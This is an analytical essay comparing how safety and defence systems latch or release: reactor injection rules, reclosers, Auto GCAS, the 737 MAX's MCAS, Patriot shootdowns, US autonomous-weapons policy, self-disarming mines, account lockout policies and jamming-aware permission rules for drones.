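- The high-pressure pumps have run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main pipes to and from the reactor is at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

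If the 50-degree margin disappears after the pumps stop, operators must turn them back on. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* set nearly the same conditions for other reactors but replaced the 1,000-gallon figure with whatever flow would keep the plant stable.

The second condition combines a dwell time with positive evidence of safety. The boiling margin is much better evidence than the pressurizer level because it shows whether the water is still liquid. At Three Mile Island the pumps had run for only two and a half minutes when the operators intervened, so the dwell time alone would have ruled out their intervention. Waiting longer would not have made the release safe, because between 20 and 60 minutes into the accident the water settled at about its boiling point, with no margin.

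A computer could apply most of this rule with only a clock, thermometers, a pressure gauge and a table of boiling points. The NRC instead put the rule in the operators' procedures. It also told operators to check pressure and other readings rather than rely on the pressurizer level alone.

#### The exception

At first the NRC also told plants to make sure that operators never overrode automatic safety systems. Sixteen days later, its *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) allowed operators to intervene if letting these systems run would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the core. The NRC's *Task II.K*, a list of actions prompted by the accident, extends the amended rule to all operating plants.

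Emergency injection carries its own risk because cold water can damage hot steel, especially under high pressure. *Task II.K* also required owners to show that the injected water would mix with the hot coolant well enough to protect the vessel from thermal shock.

False alarms caused an unexpectedly large number of unnecessary water injections at Salem-1, a nuclear plant in New Jersey. According to the NRC, operators stopped these injections after 2 to 4½ minutes. The reactor's supplier had said that the inlet could take 50 injections of water at 40°F without excessive stress, so each false alarm used up part of that allowance. The owner began working to make false alarms less frequent.

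Salem's operators stopped the pumps about as quickly as the operators at Three Mile Island did. They were right to, because their reactor wasn't losing water, whereas the one at Three Mile Island was. A minimum running time applies in both cases, so it suits a plant where a false injection causes a little wear and stopping the pumps too early can destroy the core. It would suit a plant with daily false alarms much less well.

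### Power lines that switch themselves back on

Engineers usually estimate that 70 to 90% of faults on overhead power lines are temporary. Lightning strikes, or the wind blows a branch against a wire, and current jumps through the air in an arc. Cutting the power for a moment lets the arc die out, and the air then insulates the line again.

A recloser is a switch that takes advantage of this. It opens when it detects a fault, waits for perhaps a second, and closes again. If the fault is still there, it reopens and usually waits longer before the next attempt. After three or four failed attempts, it typically changes from a self-releasing defence to a latch: it locks open, and the line stays dead until the utility resets it.

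Giving up after a few attempts makes sense because each failure is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary, and each pause clears three-quarters of the temporary faults that remain.

| Attempt | Chance beforehand that the fault is temporary | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 15% |
| 4 | 6% | 4% |

With these numbers, three attempts would restore about 79 lines out of every 100. A fourth would rescue only one more.

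The recloser has two advantages over the firewall in the earlier sections. Cutting the current often removes the threat, since an arc cannot last without it, whereas blocking an attacker does not make him give up. A release that comes too early also shows up almost at once, because the fault current returns and the switch opens again.

#### Fire season

Every failed attempt to restore power sends current back into a fault. On a wet day this mostly wears the equipment, but if a broken wire is lying in dry grass, the current can start a wildfire.

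In the example above, three attempts per fault would produce about 86 failures for every 100 faults, while preventing 79 long outages. If one failure in a million started a fire, the utility would prevent more than 900,000 outages for each fire it caused. If the chance rose to one in a thousand, it would prevent only about 900. Hardly anyone would accept a major wildfire to spare 900 neighbourhoods a few hours without power. (These are illustrative figures, and real risks vary with the wind, the vegetation and the line.)

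Later attempts prevent fewer outages for each fire they start. If one in every thousand failed attempts starts a fire, the first attempt prevents 1,500 outages per fire and the third only about 176. A utility that wanted a compromise could therefore allow only the first attempt.

California's large utilities go further and disable automatic reclosing on lines in high-risk areas when fire danger is high. A line that trips stays off until staff have established that it is safe to restore, often by inspecting it on foot or from the air. Since 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric, which serves much of northern and central California, has also used more sensitive settings that cut the power within about a tenth of a second of a fault. These measures reduce the energy that can reach dry vegetation, but they turn some harmless flickers into outages lasting hours, which is serious for people who depend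 on electric medical devices at home.

This policy can be right even if the share of faults that are temporary is the same in March and August, because the harm from a wrong release changes. A release rule that was correct when the engineers installed it can therefore become dangerous when the weather changes, and somebody has to decide when to suspend it.

### An aircraft that gives control back

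Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. To prevent this, the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014.

The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. Once the predicted path is clear of the ground, the system hands control back to the pilot. The pilot can override it throughout.

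The Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In one case over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot blacked out during a hard turn and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home.

A count of rescues leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any problems it caused. But it does show that automatic release can work at high speed and very close to the ground.

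Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment before acting. A conscious pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interferes with deliberate low flying. Its designers ranked doing no harm first and not getting in the pilot's way second, both ahead of avoiding collisions. Pilots would probably switch the system off if they found it a nuisance.

The ground-collision avoidance system's release of control is also easy to justify. The danger is a predicted collision with a hill, and a climb removes it. The system can check this before it releases control, because it can still locate the hill and the aircraft during the climb. If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft descends again, the system can take over again. The same prediction starts and stops the recovery, so a bad map or a faulty navigation system could cause errors in both.

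### An aircraft that took control again

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system that also released itself, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. If the sensor measuring that angle read too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down.

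Each MCAS activation lasted up to about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric switches on their control columns, which also moved the tail surface back. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read too high from the start of the flight. The original MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and it was using the faulty one. The crew countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

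Because of the timer, MCAS could activate again on the same bad reading. Each time it stopped, the tail surface stayed where MCAS had left it until the pilots moved it back. If a crew reversed only four-fifths of each movement, five activations would leave the tail surface one full movement out of position. The danger could therefore grow with each activation, even though the system stood down every time.

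On 10 March 2019 the same kind of false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew stopped MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail surface, but at the speed the aircraft was flying, they could not bring the nose up enough with the manual wheel. When they switched the motor back on, the false reading was still there, so MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people aboard.

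When the crew restored power to the motor, they also re-armed the system that was endangering them. The same thing had happened with Patriot in 2003.

Boeing's redesign compares the readings from both sensors and keeps MCAS from acting if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The first change makes a false engagement less likely, and the other two limit the harm if one happens. US regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

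### What made the difference

Neither latching nor self-release was consistently safer.

| System | What ends the engagement | If it then detects danger again | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor injection under the 1979 rules | An operator, once the conditions are met | The operator restarts the pumps | More water in the system and some stress on the metal |
| Recloser | A timer | It opens again, and locks open after a few attempts | Normally nothing |
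| Auto GCAS | A predicted path clear of the ground | It takes control again | The aircraft is higher |
| Original MCAS | The end of its movement, or the pilot's switch | It pushes the nose down again, without limit | The tail surface is still tilted |

Of the four, the recloser releases on the weakest evidence, because its timer runs out whether or not the fault has cleared. This is tolerable because a wrong release lasts a fraction of a second and, outside fire season, does little harm. Guessing would be too dangerous for Auto GCAS a few hundred feet above a hillside, but it measures the danger directly, and its own actions don't distort the measurement.

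MCAS lacked both good evidence and a limit on repetition. It needed a latch that kept it off after one disputed activation, because the safe state for an aircraft with a faulty sensor was to leave control to the pilots. A latch that kept MCAS pushing the nose down until someone reset the system would not have helped. A recloser that locks open also limits repetition, but it ends with its defence engaged, which is the safe state for a power line except for the people who need electricity.

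The release at Three Mile Island was wrong, but it did not have to ruin the core. The fuel did not begin to overheat for more than an hour and a half, and full injection during that time could have replaced the lost water. A recloser that restored the current too early would have cut it off again at once, but in the reactor the correction depended on the same people who believed there was already too much water.

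## Weapons that stop by themselves, and people who stop them too late

The main safety argument for automatic stand-down is that a machine could stop a mistaken engagement faster than a person. Defensive weapons sometimes engage the wrong target, and the engagement then continues until someone notices and stops it. An air-defence crew may have less than a minute to do this, and people often can't act in time. A weapon that can stop itself should therefore do less harm.

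False engagements happen. Hawley, who investigated Patriot's mistakes for the US Army, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2017 he wrote that similar mistakes still turned up in tests of new Patriot software.

Ending a false engagement does usually depend on a person. Phalanx ceases fire by itself, but only after its target has broken up or vanished, which doesn't protect a friendly aircraft. The claims that people step in too late and that a machine would do better are weaker.

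### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, so its computer has many more chances to misidentify something. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched the mode on. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the mode too much after the war, and then reduced its crews' experience and training.

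On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target and was allowed under the rules to fire in self-defence.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, received no reply and fired. It lacked its usual links to headquarters, which might have supplied a second opinion. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

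This battery may not have been in automatic mode. Hawley writes that commanders afterwards put the launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in that mode, which suggests that it was. But the British account describes a crew deciding to fire, which suggests that a person approved the launch. If so, the Tornado shootdown is evidence that people approve launches too readily, but little evidence about whether they veto them too late.

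The F-18 was shot down on 2 April, ten days after the first shooting. This case is clearer because the batteries were certainly in automatic mode when the tactical director readied the launchers after a false ballistic-missile track appeared. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own radar for the last part of the flight. That radar picked up the F-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

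An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the launch, and recommended formally reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley thinks the director did not deserve the reprimand. He calls the board's conclusion an obvious case of hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

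A Patriot missile can cover 20 kilometres in well under half a minute. In that time the director would have had to realise that the track was false and order an abort. The board may be right that the signs were there, but it had much longer to look at them than the director did.

Whichever of them is right, nobody stopped the missile, but the disagreement affects the remedy. If a better-trained director would have aborted the shot, the Army could solve much of the problem by training directors, and the case for a weapon that stops itself is weaker.

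Two shootings also show only that people sometimes intervene too late, not how often. Inquiries follow crashes, so they miss the cases where a crew spots a bad track and blocks the launch in time. Some of the near misses of 1991 may have been such cases. Estimating the rate of late intervention would require a count of them.

### Why supervisors are late

The stronger evidence is that the causes of the delay are well known and hard to remove. Hawley described most of them in an unpublished 1992 paper. More than a decade later, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

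After the shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this. People are poor at watching a system that almost never goes wrong, and each uneventful day gives them another reason to skip a check. When something unusual happens, they first have to work out what the system has been doing, which uses up the time they have to stop it.

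Simulator training can make up for some of what operators lose as the machine does more of the work, but it is difficult to train anyone for the extreme situations where intervention matters most. The Army's drills before 2003 made the problem worse by rewarding crews for following procedures by rote.

The Army changed its training after the shootings. It taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classification of a track, and it added oversight of decisions to engage. But Hawley found in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still moved on before they had become truly proficient.

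More suspicious operators who insist on checking every track may keep the system from firing in time against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, but he objects that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real human control over a specific attack. The operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice instead of simply trusting it. Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to abort. The Patriot crews could abort, but that ability was of little use without the three conditions.

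Bode and Watts consider training necessary but don't think it can guarantee control. They also warn that the problem may spread, because armed forces that have used air defences this way for decades come to regard a minimal human role as normal. That would weaken efforts to write a stricter standard into international law. They want a treaty that requires meaningful human control.

### What a machine would need to detect

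A faster abort would not by itself have saved the F-18. The computer had produced the false track, and nothing would have triggered an automatic stop while it continued to classify that track as a ballistic missile. A machine can end a false engagement only if it receives some evidence that the engagement is false.

In the F-18 case, the target's speed may have provided such evidence. A ballistic missile can fall at more than a kilometre a second, several times the speed of a fighter on an ordinary flight. An interceptor could check its target's speed and steer away or destroy itself if the target was too slow to be a ballistic missile. In the Tornado case, the battery could have kept checking its classification after launch and aborted once the aircraft's course no longer fitted an anti-radiation missile. This would be an automatic version of the Army's "hold fire" order. It is unknown whether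 either check would have worked in the few seconds available.

Bode and Watts also examined the shootings of three airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The three shootings killed 764 people. In each case people chose to fire, so these were failures of approval. The same kind of failure occurred in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected.

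The shooting down of Iran Air 655 is some of the best evidence for automated checks on a decision to fire. The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* believed that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A program that compared the stated reason for firing with the recorded altitude could have found the contradiction at once. But to prevent the shot, it would have had to overrule a captain who thought his ship was under attack, and few navies would give a program that power. They might accept no more than a loud warning.

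Any automatic abort will also cancel some engagements against real threats. Suppose that a share *q* of engagements are false. The abort catches a share *a* of these, each of which would have done harm *F*, and it wrongly cancels a share *b* of the true ones, each of which then costs *L*. The abort reduces the total harm if

*qaF* > (1 − *q*)*bL*, or equivalently *a*/*b* > (1 − *q*)*L* / (*qF*).

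With two false engagements in 11, (1 − *q*)/*q* is 4.5. If a missile that gets through does as much harm as a mistaken shot, the abort needs to be at least 4.5 times as likely to trigger on a false engagement as on a true one.

A missile that gets through can do much more harm than that. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, while the two Patriot mistakes of 2003 killed three people, an average of 1.5 per mistake. If every missile that got through were as deadly as the one at Dhahran, the required ratio would rise to 84, and an abort that caught half of the false engagements could cancel no more than 0.6% of the true ones. If only one missile in ten were that deadly and the rest did no harm, the abort could cancel up to about 6%.

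These figures are rough and come from a tiny sample. They count only deaths, and they leave out the chance that a battery gets a second shot after a wrongful abort. Still, they show why the speed of the abort matters less than its accuracy. Accuracy may fall in a war, because an enemy who learns what triggers the abort can try to imitate it.

A check before launch avoids part of this problem. If the evidence is doubtful, the system can wait a few seconds and check again. The British inquiry thought this would probably have saved the Tornado. The battery still has its missile if the threat proves real.

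### The American rule on stopping

American policy requires some weapons to stop by themselves. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and some less autonomous ones. Such a weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

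For example, a commander might send an armed drone to spend 40 minutes searching a particular valley for missile launchers. If the drone has not completed its attack when the time is up, it must abort the attack or request permission to continue. If no operator answers, the engagement ends, whereas in Patriot's automatic mode it would proceed.

The directive requires design, testing and training that together give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave in this way. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon uses AI, the department must be able to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour.

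The duty to terminate depends on the limits of the engagement and would not catch most mistakes made within them. The battery fired at the F-18 at a time and place it was supposed to be defending, after the system had classified the aircraft as a permitted kind of target. A weapon could meet the requirement in full and still make the same mistake. The duty also does not end a defensive posture. If the commander intends to defend an air base for as long as the war lasts, the battery can complete one engagement after another without reaching a limit that would make it stand down.

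The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it does not require a program that isolates servers to stop or ask an operator. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Air defences like Patriot have a much narrower exemption. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks and target only objects, not people. They must still meet the standard for terminating an engagement.

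The review's effect is hard to judge. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a policy, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

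#### Control before or during the attack

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) finds a different gap in the directive, which details how to get a weapon approved for development but gives commanders little guidance on when to use it. He proposes rules on who may plan such missions, who may authorise them, what restrictions apply and who must answer for mistakes. He thinks the debate focuses too narrowly on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. He argues that people are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

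Bode and Watts take nearly the opposite view. They consider the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use decisive, and would not accept decisions made during development as a substitute.

Automatic stand-down fits Deveraux's position more easily, since a person can set the release condition along with the rest of the mission. But a condition set in advance covers only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. The Army knew before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify tracks and could have prepared for that. It is less likely that anyone would have written a rule for a director who readies launchers under a false track without realising that they will fire. A person with time and good information is still the best protection against mistakes like that, but people in air defence seldom have either.

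#### Changes in 2026

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to have been published by early October. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that it should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse the categories of weapon. The categories also matter for the duty to stop, since a system like Patriot can belong to different ones depending on its mode.

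Other American policy is moving towards having people supervise systems rather than approve each action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But Hawley found that people are bad at monitoring, and the speed of future warfare, which the Pentagon gives as the reason for the change, would leave them even less time to do it.

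The Senate's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing requirements into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it does not define. As of June 2026 the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

### Mines that disarm themselves

Mines, which the directive does not cover, have the oldest automatic stand-down of any weapon. A mine engages whatever sets it off, usually only once, and nobody can take back the explosion, so the stand-down has to end the mine's posture, meaning its readiness to explode.

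During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid mines at sea. Some broke loose and went on sinking merchant and fishing boats after the peace. The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 responded with three rules on when a weapon must become harmless:

- A drifting contact mine must do so within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must do so as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
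- A torpedo must do so when it has missed its target.

The rule for drifting mines uses a timer. The other two rules use an event that the weapon can detect mechanically, such as the loss of tension in a mooring cable. They work better because the event means the weapon is no longer where its owner wanted it. However, the convention had a large gap, because states that did not yet have such mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, with no deadline.

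Modern land mines can have both a self-destruct timer, which detonates the mine, and self-deactivation, which makes the mine inert when it loses something it needs, typically battery power. Self-deactivation is a good backup because it doesn't depend on any part working. If the battery runs down before the timer can detonate the mine, the mine also can't explode when somebody steps on it.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 mines with a two-day self-destruct timer and batteries that last 90 days. As illustrative rates, assume one in ten fails to self-destruct, and one in a hundred of those also fails to deactivate. Ten mines are still live after 90 days. The table shows how much danger each group contributes over 30 years, measured in mine-days, where one mine-day is one live mine for one day.

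| Group | Mines | Time live | Mine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explode on time | 9,000 | 2 days | 18,000 |
| Fail to explode, then deactivate | 990 | 90 days | 89,100 |
| Never disarm | 10 | 30 years | 109,500 |

The total is about 217,000 mine-days. Ten thousand ordinary mines left in place for 30 years would produce nearly 110 million, so the two mechanisms remove about 99.8% of the exposure. But only ten mines account for half of the remaining exposure, mainly in the years after the fighting, when farmers have returned to their fields.

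The 990 deactivated mines look the same as the ten live ones and still contain explosive, so a clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous. Deactivation protects the person who steps on a mine but saves the clearance team hardly any work. If nine in ten mines also self-destructed, the team would have only 100 to find, one of them live.

#### A timer and the end of a war

One objection is that the timer runs regardless of whether the war is over. The mines may stop working on the second day while the enemy is still advancing, or stay live for another 40 hours after a ceasefire.

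Defenders of timers can reply that an army which still needs the minefield can lay another one. This puts the burden on the people who want the danger to continue. With ordinary mines, someone has to remember where they are and return after the war to remove them, which may not happen because armies lose their records, retreat or cease to exist. A timer still works in those cases because it doesn't need an order.

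This reply is strong when the army can easily replace its mines, but weaker when it can't. A small unit guarding its flank may have no more mines, or no safe way to lay them, so its own soldiers will suffer if the mines shut off too early. When mines shut off too late, most of the harm falls on civilians and clearance teams. An army that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to set the timer too long, which is a good reason for the law to limit its choice.

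Many governments don't think a timer makes these weapons acceptable. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines (mines that explode when a person steps on or approaches them), including those that disarm themselves. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

Deveraux uses mines as a precedent for autonomous weapons, since armies have long let mines kill without anyone supervising the moment of the attack. The precedent also supports requiring a built-in limit on how long mines stay live, because once an army has laid a minefield, its soldiers may have no practical way to correct a mistake. The same reasoning applies to any weapon that can stay active after its operator can no longer reach it.

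## How an attacker can exploit a stand-down, or the lack of one

The main security argument against automatic stand-down is that an attacker who knows the release condition can exploit it. He can stay quiet until the defence ends, fake the evidence of safety that the system checks for, or make the system or its operator end the defence while he is still attacking.

An attacker can exploit a latch by triggering it on purpose, which disrupts the defender's own work. Waiting gains him nothing, because the latch doesn't release on its own. Suppose a hospital's records server isolates itself at the first sign of ransomware and stays isolated until an engineer has inspected it. An attacker who can fake that sign can cut the doctors off from their records without breaking into anything.

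The program sketched earlier as a replacement for Fail2Ban's fixed ban has a weakness of this kind. It lifts a block if at least two of three trial logins succeed, so an attacker who has his own account on the site can log in to it to get the block lifted. After three releases in a day, the program treats his address as harmless and only sends alerts. He could reach that point in about 45 minutes and then guess passwords without being blocked until an administrator stepped in. The wholesaler could prevent this by counting only successful logins to accounts where earlier logins had failed. In the office example, though, everyone would then have to wait until the person who had forgotten a password remembered it.

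### Guessing passwords and locking people out

Blocking network addresses does little against an attacker who can guess passwords from thousands of them. The *Authentication Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, therefore advises counting failed logins for each account, whatever address they come from. But anyone who knows a username can then get that account blocked by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

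Suppose a site blocks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong guesses. An attacker who returns whenever the block ends can do so 96 times a day, which gives him about 480 guesses. If the site locks the account permanently, he gets only five. Some real policies are looser. Tarleton State University's *AC-7* requires a lock of at least 15 minutes after ten failures, and the shortest permitted lock would allow about 960 guesses a day.

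The same guesses also lock the owner out. Under the 15-minute rule, an attacker has to send five wrong guesses every 15 minutes, or 480 a day, to keep the owner out. Under the permanent lock, five wrong guesses keep the owner out until an administrator intervenes. A rule that allows fewer guesses therefore makes it easier to lock someone out.

*CompChall* (2011), a paper on password guessing, cites a report from Yahoo that auction bidders locked their rivals' accounts by entering wrong passwords. The paper also notes that a timed lock doesn't prevent this, because a program can send more wrong passwords each time the lock ends.

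A permanent lock is also less effective than it looks against an attacker with many targets. Suppose he tries the five most common passwords on each of 10,000 accounts, and 1% of users have chosen one of them. He gets into about 100 accounts, and the lock shuts out the other 9,900 users. With the 15-minute block, he would get into the same 100 accounts and the other users could soon log in again, but he could then try five more passwords.

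*CompChall* estimates that if each user gets locked out once every five years, support costs at least $5 per user per year, or $25 per lockout. At that price, unlocking 9,900 accounts would cost about $250,000. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing websites, says that having an administrator unlock accounts is the most secure method but takes up the administrator's time. It adds that administrators need a way to recover their own accounts, since an attacker could lock those too.

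### Lengthening blocks and the NIST limit

Many systems make each block longer than the last. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, gives the example of a device that locks for 1 minute after 5 wrong guesses, 3 minutes after 10 and 30 minutes after 20. An attacker who makes 20 wrong guesses is blocked for 34 minutes in total, while someone who mistypes once or twice is not blocked at all.

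OWASP describes a version that starts with a wait of about one second and doubles it after each failure. The attacker can then make his *n*th guess after

2^(*n* − 1) − 1 seconds.

The table compares the three rules, assuming that he guesses as soon as each block ends.

| Rule | Guesses in the first day | Guesses in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Five guesses, then 15 minutes | 480 | 175,200 |
| One second, doubling without limit | 17 | 25 |
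| Five guesses, then a permanent lock | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the wait after each failure is much less severe than a permanent lock for someone who makes an honest mistake, since two slips add only three seconds in all. But without an upper limit, the waits gradually grow until they are effectively a permanent lock. After the 17th failure the next wait is about 18 hours, and after the 25th it is 194 days. If an attacker caused those failures, the owner would have to wait that long.

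The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require a site to disable a password or other login method after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. The owner must then register it again. Organisations may choose a lower limit. NIST weighed the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The 15-minute block would not meet this standard by itself, because an attacker would reach 100 failures in under five hours.

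This is still a latch, so NIST also lists ways to stop an attacker from using it against the owner. A site may make users wait longer between attempts as they near the limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. It may also use tests that screen out bots, or check whether a login's address, location and timing are normal for that user.

NIST also advises sites to disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully. This release is based on positive evidence, but the login proves only that the owner is present, and an attacker may still be guessing. If the owner logs in every morning, the attacker could make up to 99 guesses a day without reaching the limit, or about 36,000 a year. Waits that grow as failures accumulate would reduce that number considerably.

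Another method considers which passwords are tried as well as how many. Attackers start with popular passwords, which an owner's typing errors seldom match. According to *AdaptAuth* (2025), systems such as DALock can therefore lock an account quickly when someone keeps trying popular passwords, without penalizing an owner who mistypes. This protects better against guessing, but someone who wants to lock the owner out can type popular passwords on purpose.

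Many sites have avoided the problem by not locking accounts at all. *AdaptAuth* cites a survey by Bonneau and Preibusch in which 126 of 150 web applications still allowed a login after 100 failed attempts.

### Weapons that lose permission when jammed

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examined the same problem for weapons in an article published in August 2026 by the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can circle while looking for a target. It loses its radio link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so its software withdraws its permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If one good reading restores permission, an enemy who controls the interference can influence when the weapon may fire.

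Oktenli argues that permission should contract at once but return only on evidence that lasts, that an independent source confirms, or that comes with fresh approval from an operator. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator when it can't stay within its limits, but he thinks that regaining permission needs its own rule. He sets out four requirements:

1. Developers define what must be true for each type of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. Legal and operational reviewers see these conditions before the weapon enters service.
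2. A failed condition removes permission immediately, but recovery takes longer. One clean reading should not cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones.
3. Restored permission is valid only for the evidence that earned it. If the target track, navigation data or software version changes before the weapon fires, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They record what the weapon has permission to do while they jam and deceive it, and look for permission that returns too early or flickers on and off.

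Here the defence stops automatically and is slow to re-arm, whereas a defence usually starts automatically and runs until a person stops it. This can make sense under the earlier rule for firing, because when a mistaken attack would do great harm, the weapon needs strong evidence to fire and much less to hold back.

#### Buying safety with a jammer

Oktenli himself raises the obvious objection that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to keep himself safe. Automated network defences could have the same weakness. The rules proposed by Kang and colleagues limit an agent to giving advice whenever its information about planned changes is missing, so an intruder who cut off that information would stop the agent from acting.

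Oktenli replies that enemies already jam weapons, and that letting a weapon keep full permission to attack when its evidence is bad doesn't defeat the jamming. He would have designers decide beforehand what a weapon may still do with degraded data. It might keep tracking a target, move to a better position or return to a designated area. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent sensors on board agree.

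This reply answers the claim that a jammed weapon should carry on as if nothing had happened. It only partly answers the worry that jamming would protect the enemy, because a weapon that can navigate but not attack does the enemy no harm. Whether it can still attack depends on whether its other sensors are good enough to identify a target. The war in Ukraine suggests that such alternatives help. Defense Update, a trade publication, reports that jamming kept many small Ukrainian drones from launching in 2023, while Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which have several means of navigation, fared better over time. But navigating to a fixed position is easier than confirming that a vehicle is hostile.

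Immediate contraction is also not always right. When a sensor fails, the crew loses the information that sensor would have added but keeps what it already knew. Suppose a warship is under attack far from any civilian traffic, and 95% of the fast objects approaching it have been missiles. If the crew needs to be 80% sure before firing, losing one sensor should not stop it from firing. Near a busy airport, the same loss probably should stop it. Oktenli allows for such differences, and says that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

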